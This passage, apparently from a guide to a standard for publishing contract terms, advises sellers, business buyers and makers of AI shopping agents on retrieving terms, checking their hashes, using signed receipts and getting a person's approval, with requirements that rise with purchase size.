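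The standard is technically easiest to adopt for makers of shopping agents. Their software needs to make one small request per seller per day, and can use the terms link in the checkout if the seller has no file. But downloading the terms may count as notice to the customer, so some makers may be tempted not to have their agents look for them. That would serve customers poorly, because they need to hear about the clauses most likely to cost them money before they pay.

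The table uses the same $10 and $10,000 limits as the project's example buyer. Companies with smaller budgets should lower them.

| | Under $10 | $10 to $10,000 | Over $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller** | Publish Level 1 if the terms are already a standalone file. Add the hash only if software can keep it up to date. | Use Level 2 for subscriptions and for terms that change often. Put the hash on the receipt and sign it. | Ask for a signed acceptance and return a signed receipt. Support LCP's format if customers request it. |
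| **Business buyer** | Accept sellers without the file. Cap total spending and save the terms once per version. | Prefer sellers that publish a hash. Use a framework agreement for regular suppliers. | Have a person read the terms. Require the seller's signature on the hash, the price and the order number, with or without LCP. |
| **Maker of shopping agents** | Look for the file once a day per seller, and reuse the result. | Check the hash if there is one. Warn the user about non-refundable prices and automatic renewal. | Stop until a person approves, show that person the full terms, and keep the signed record where the user can download it. |
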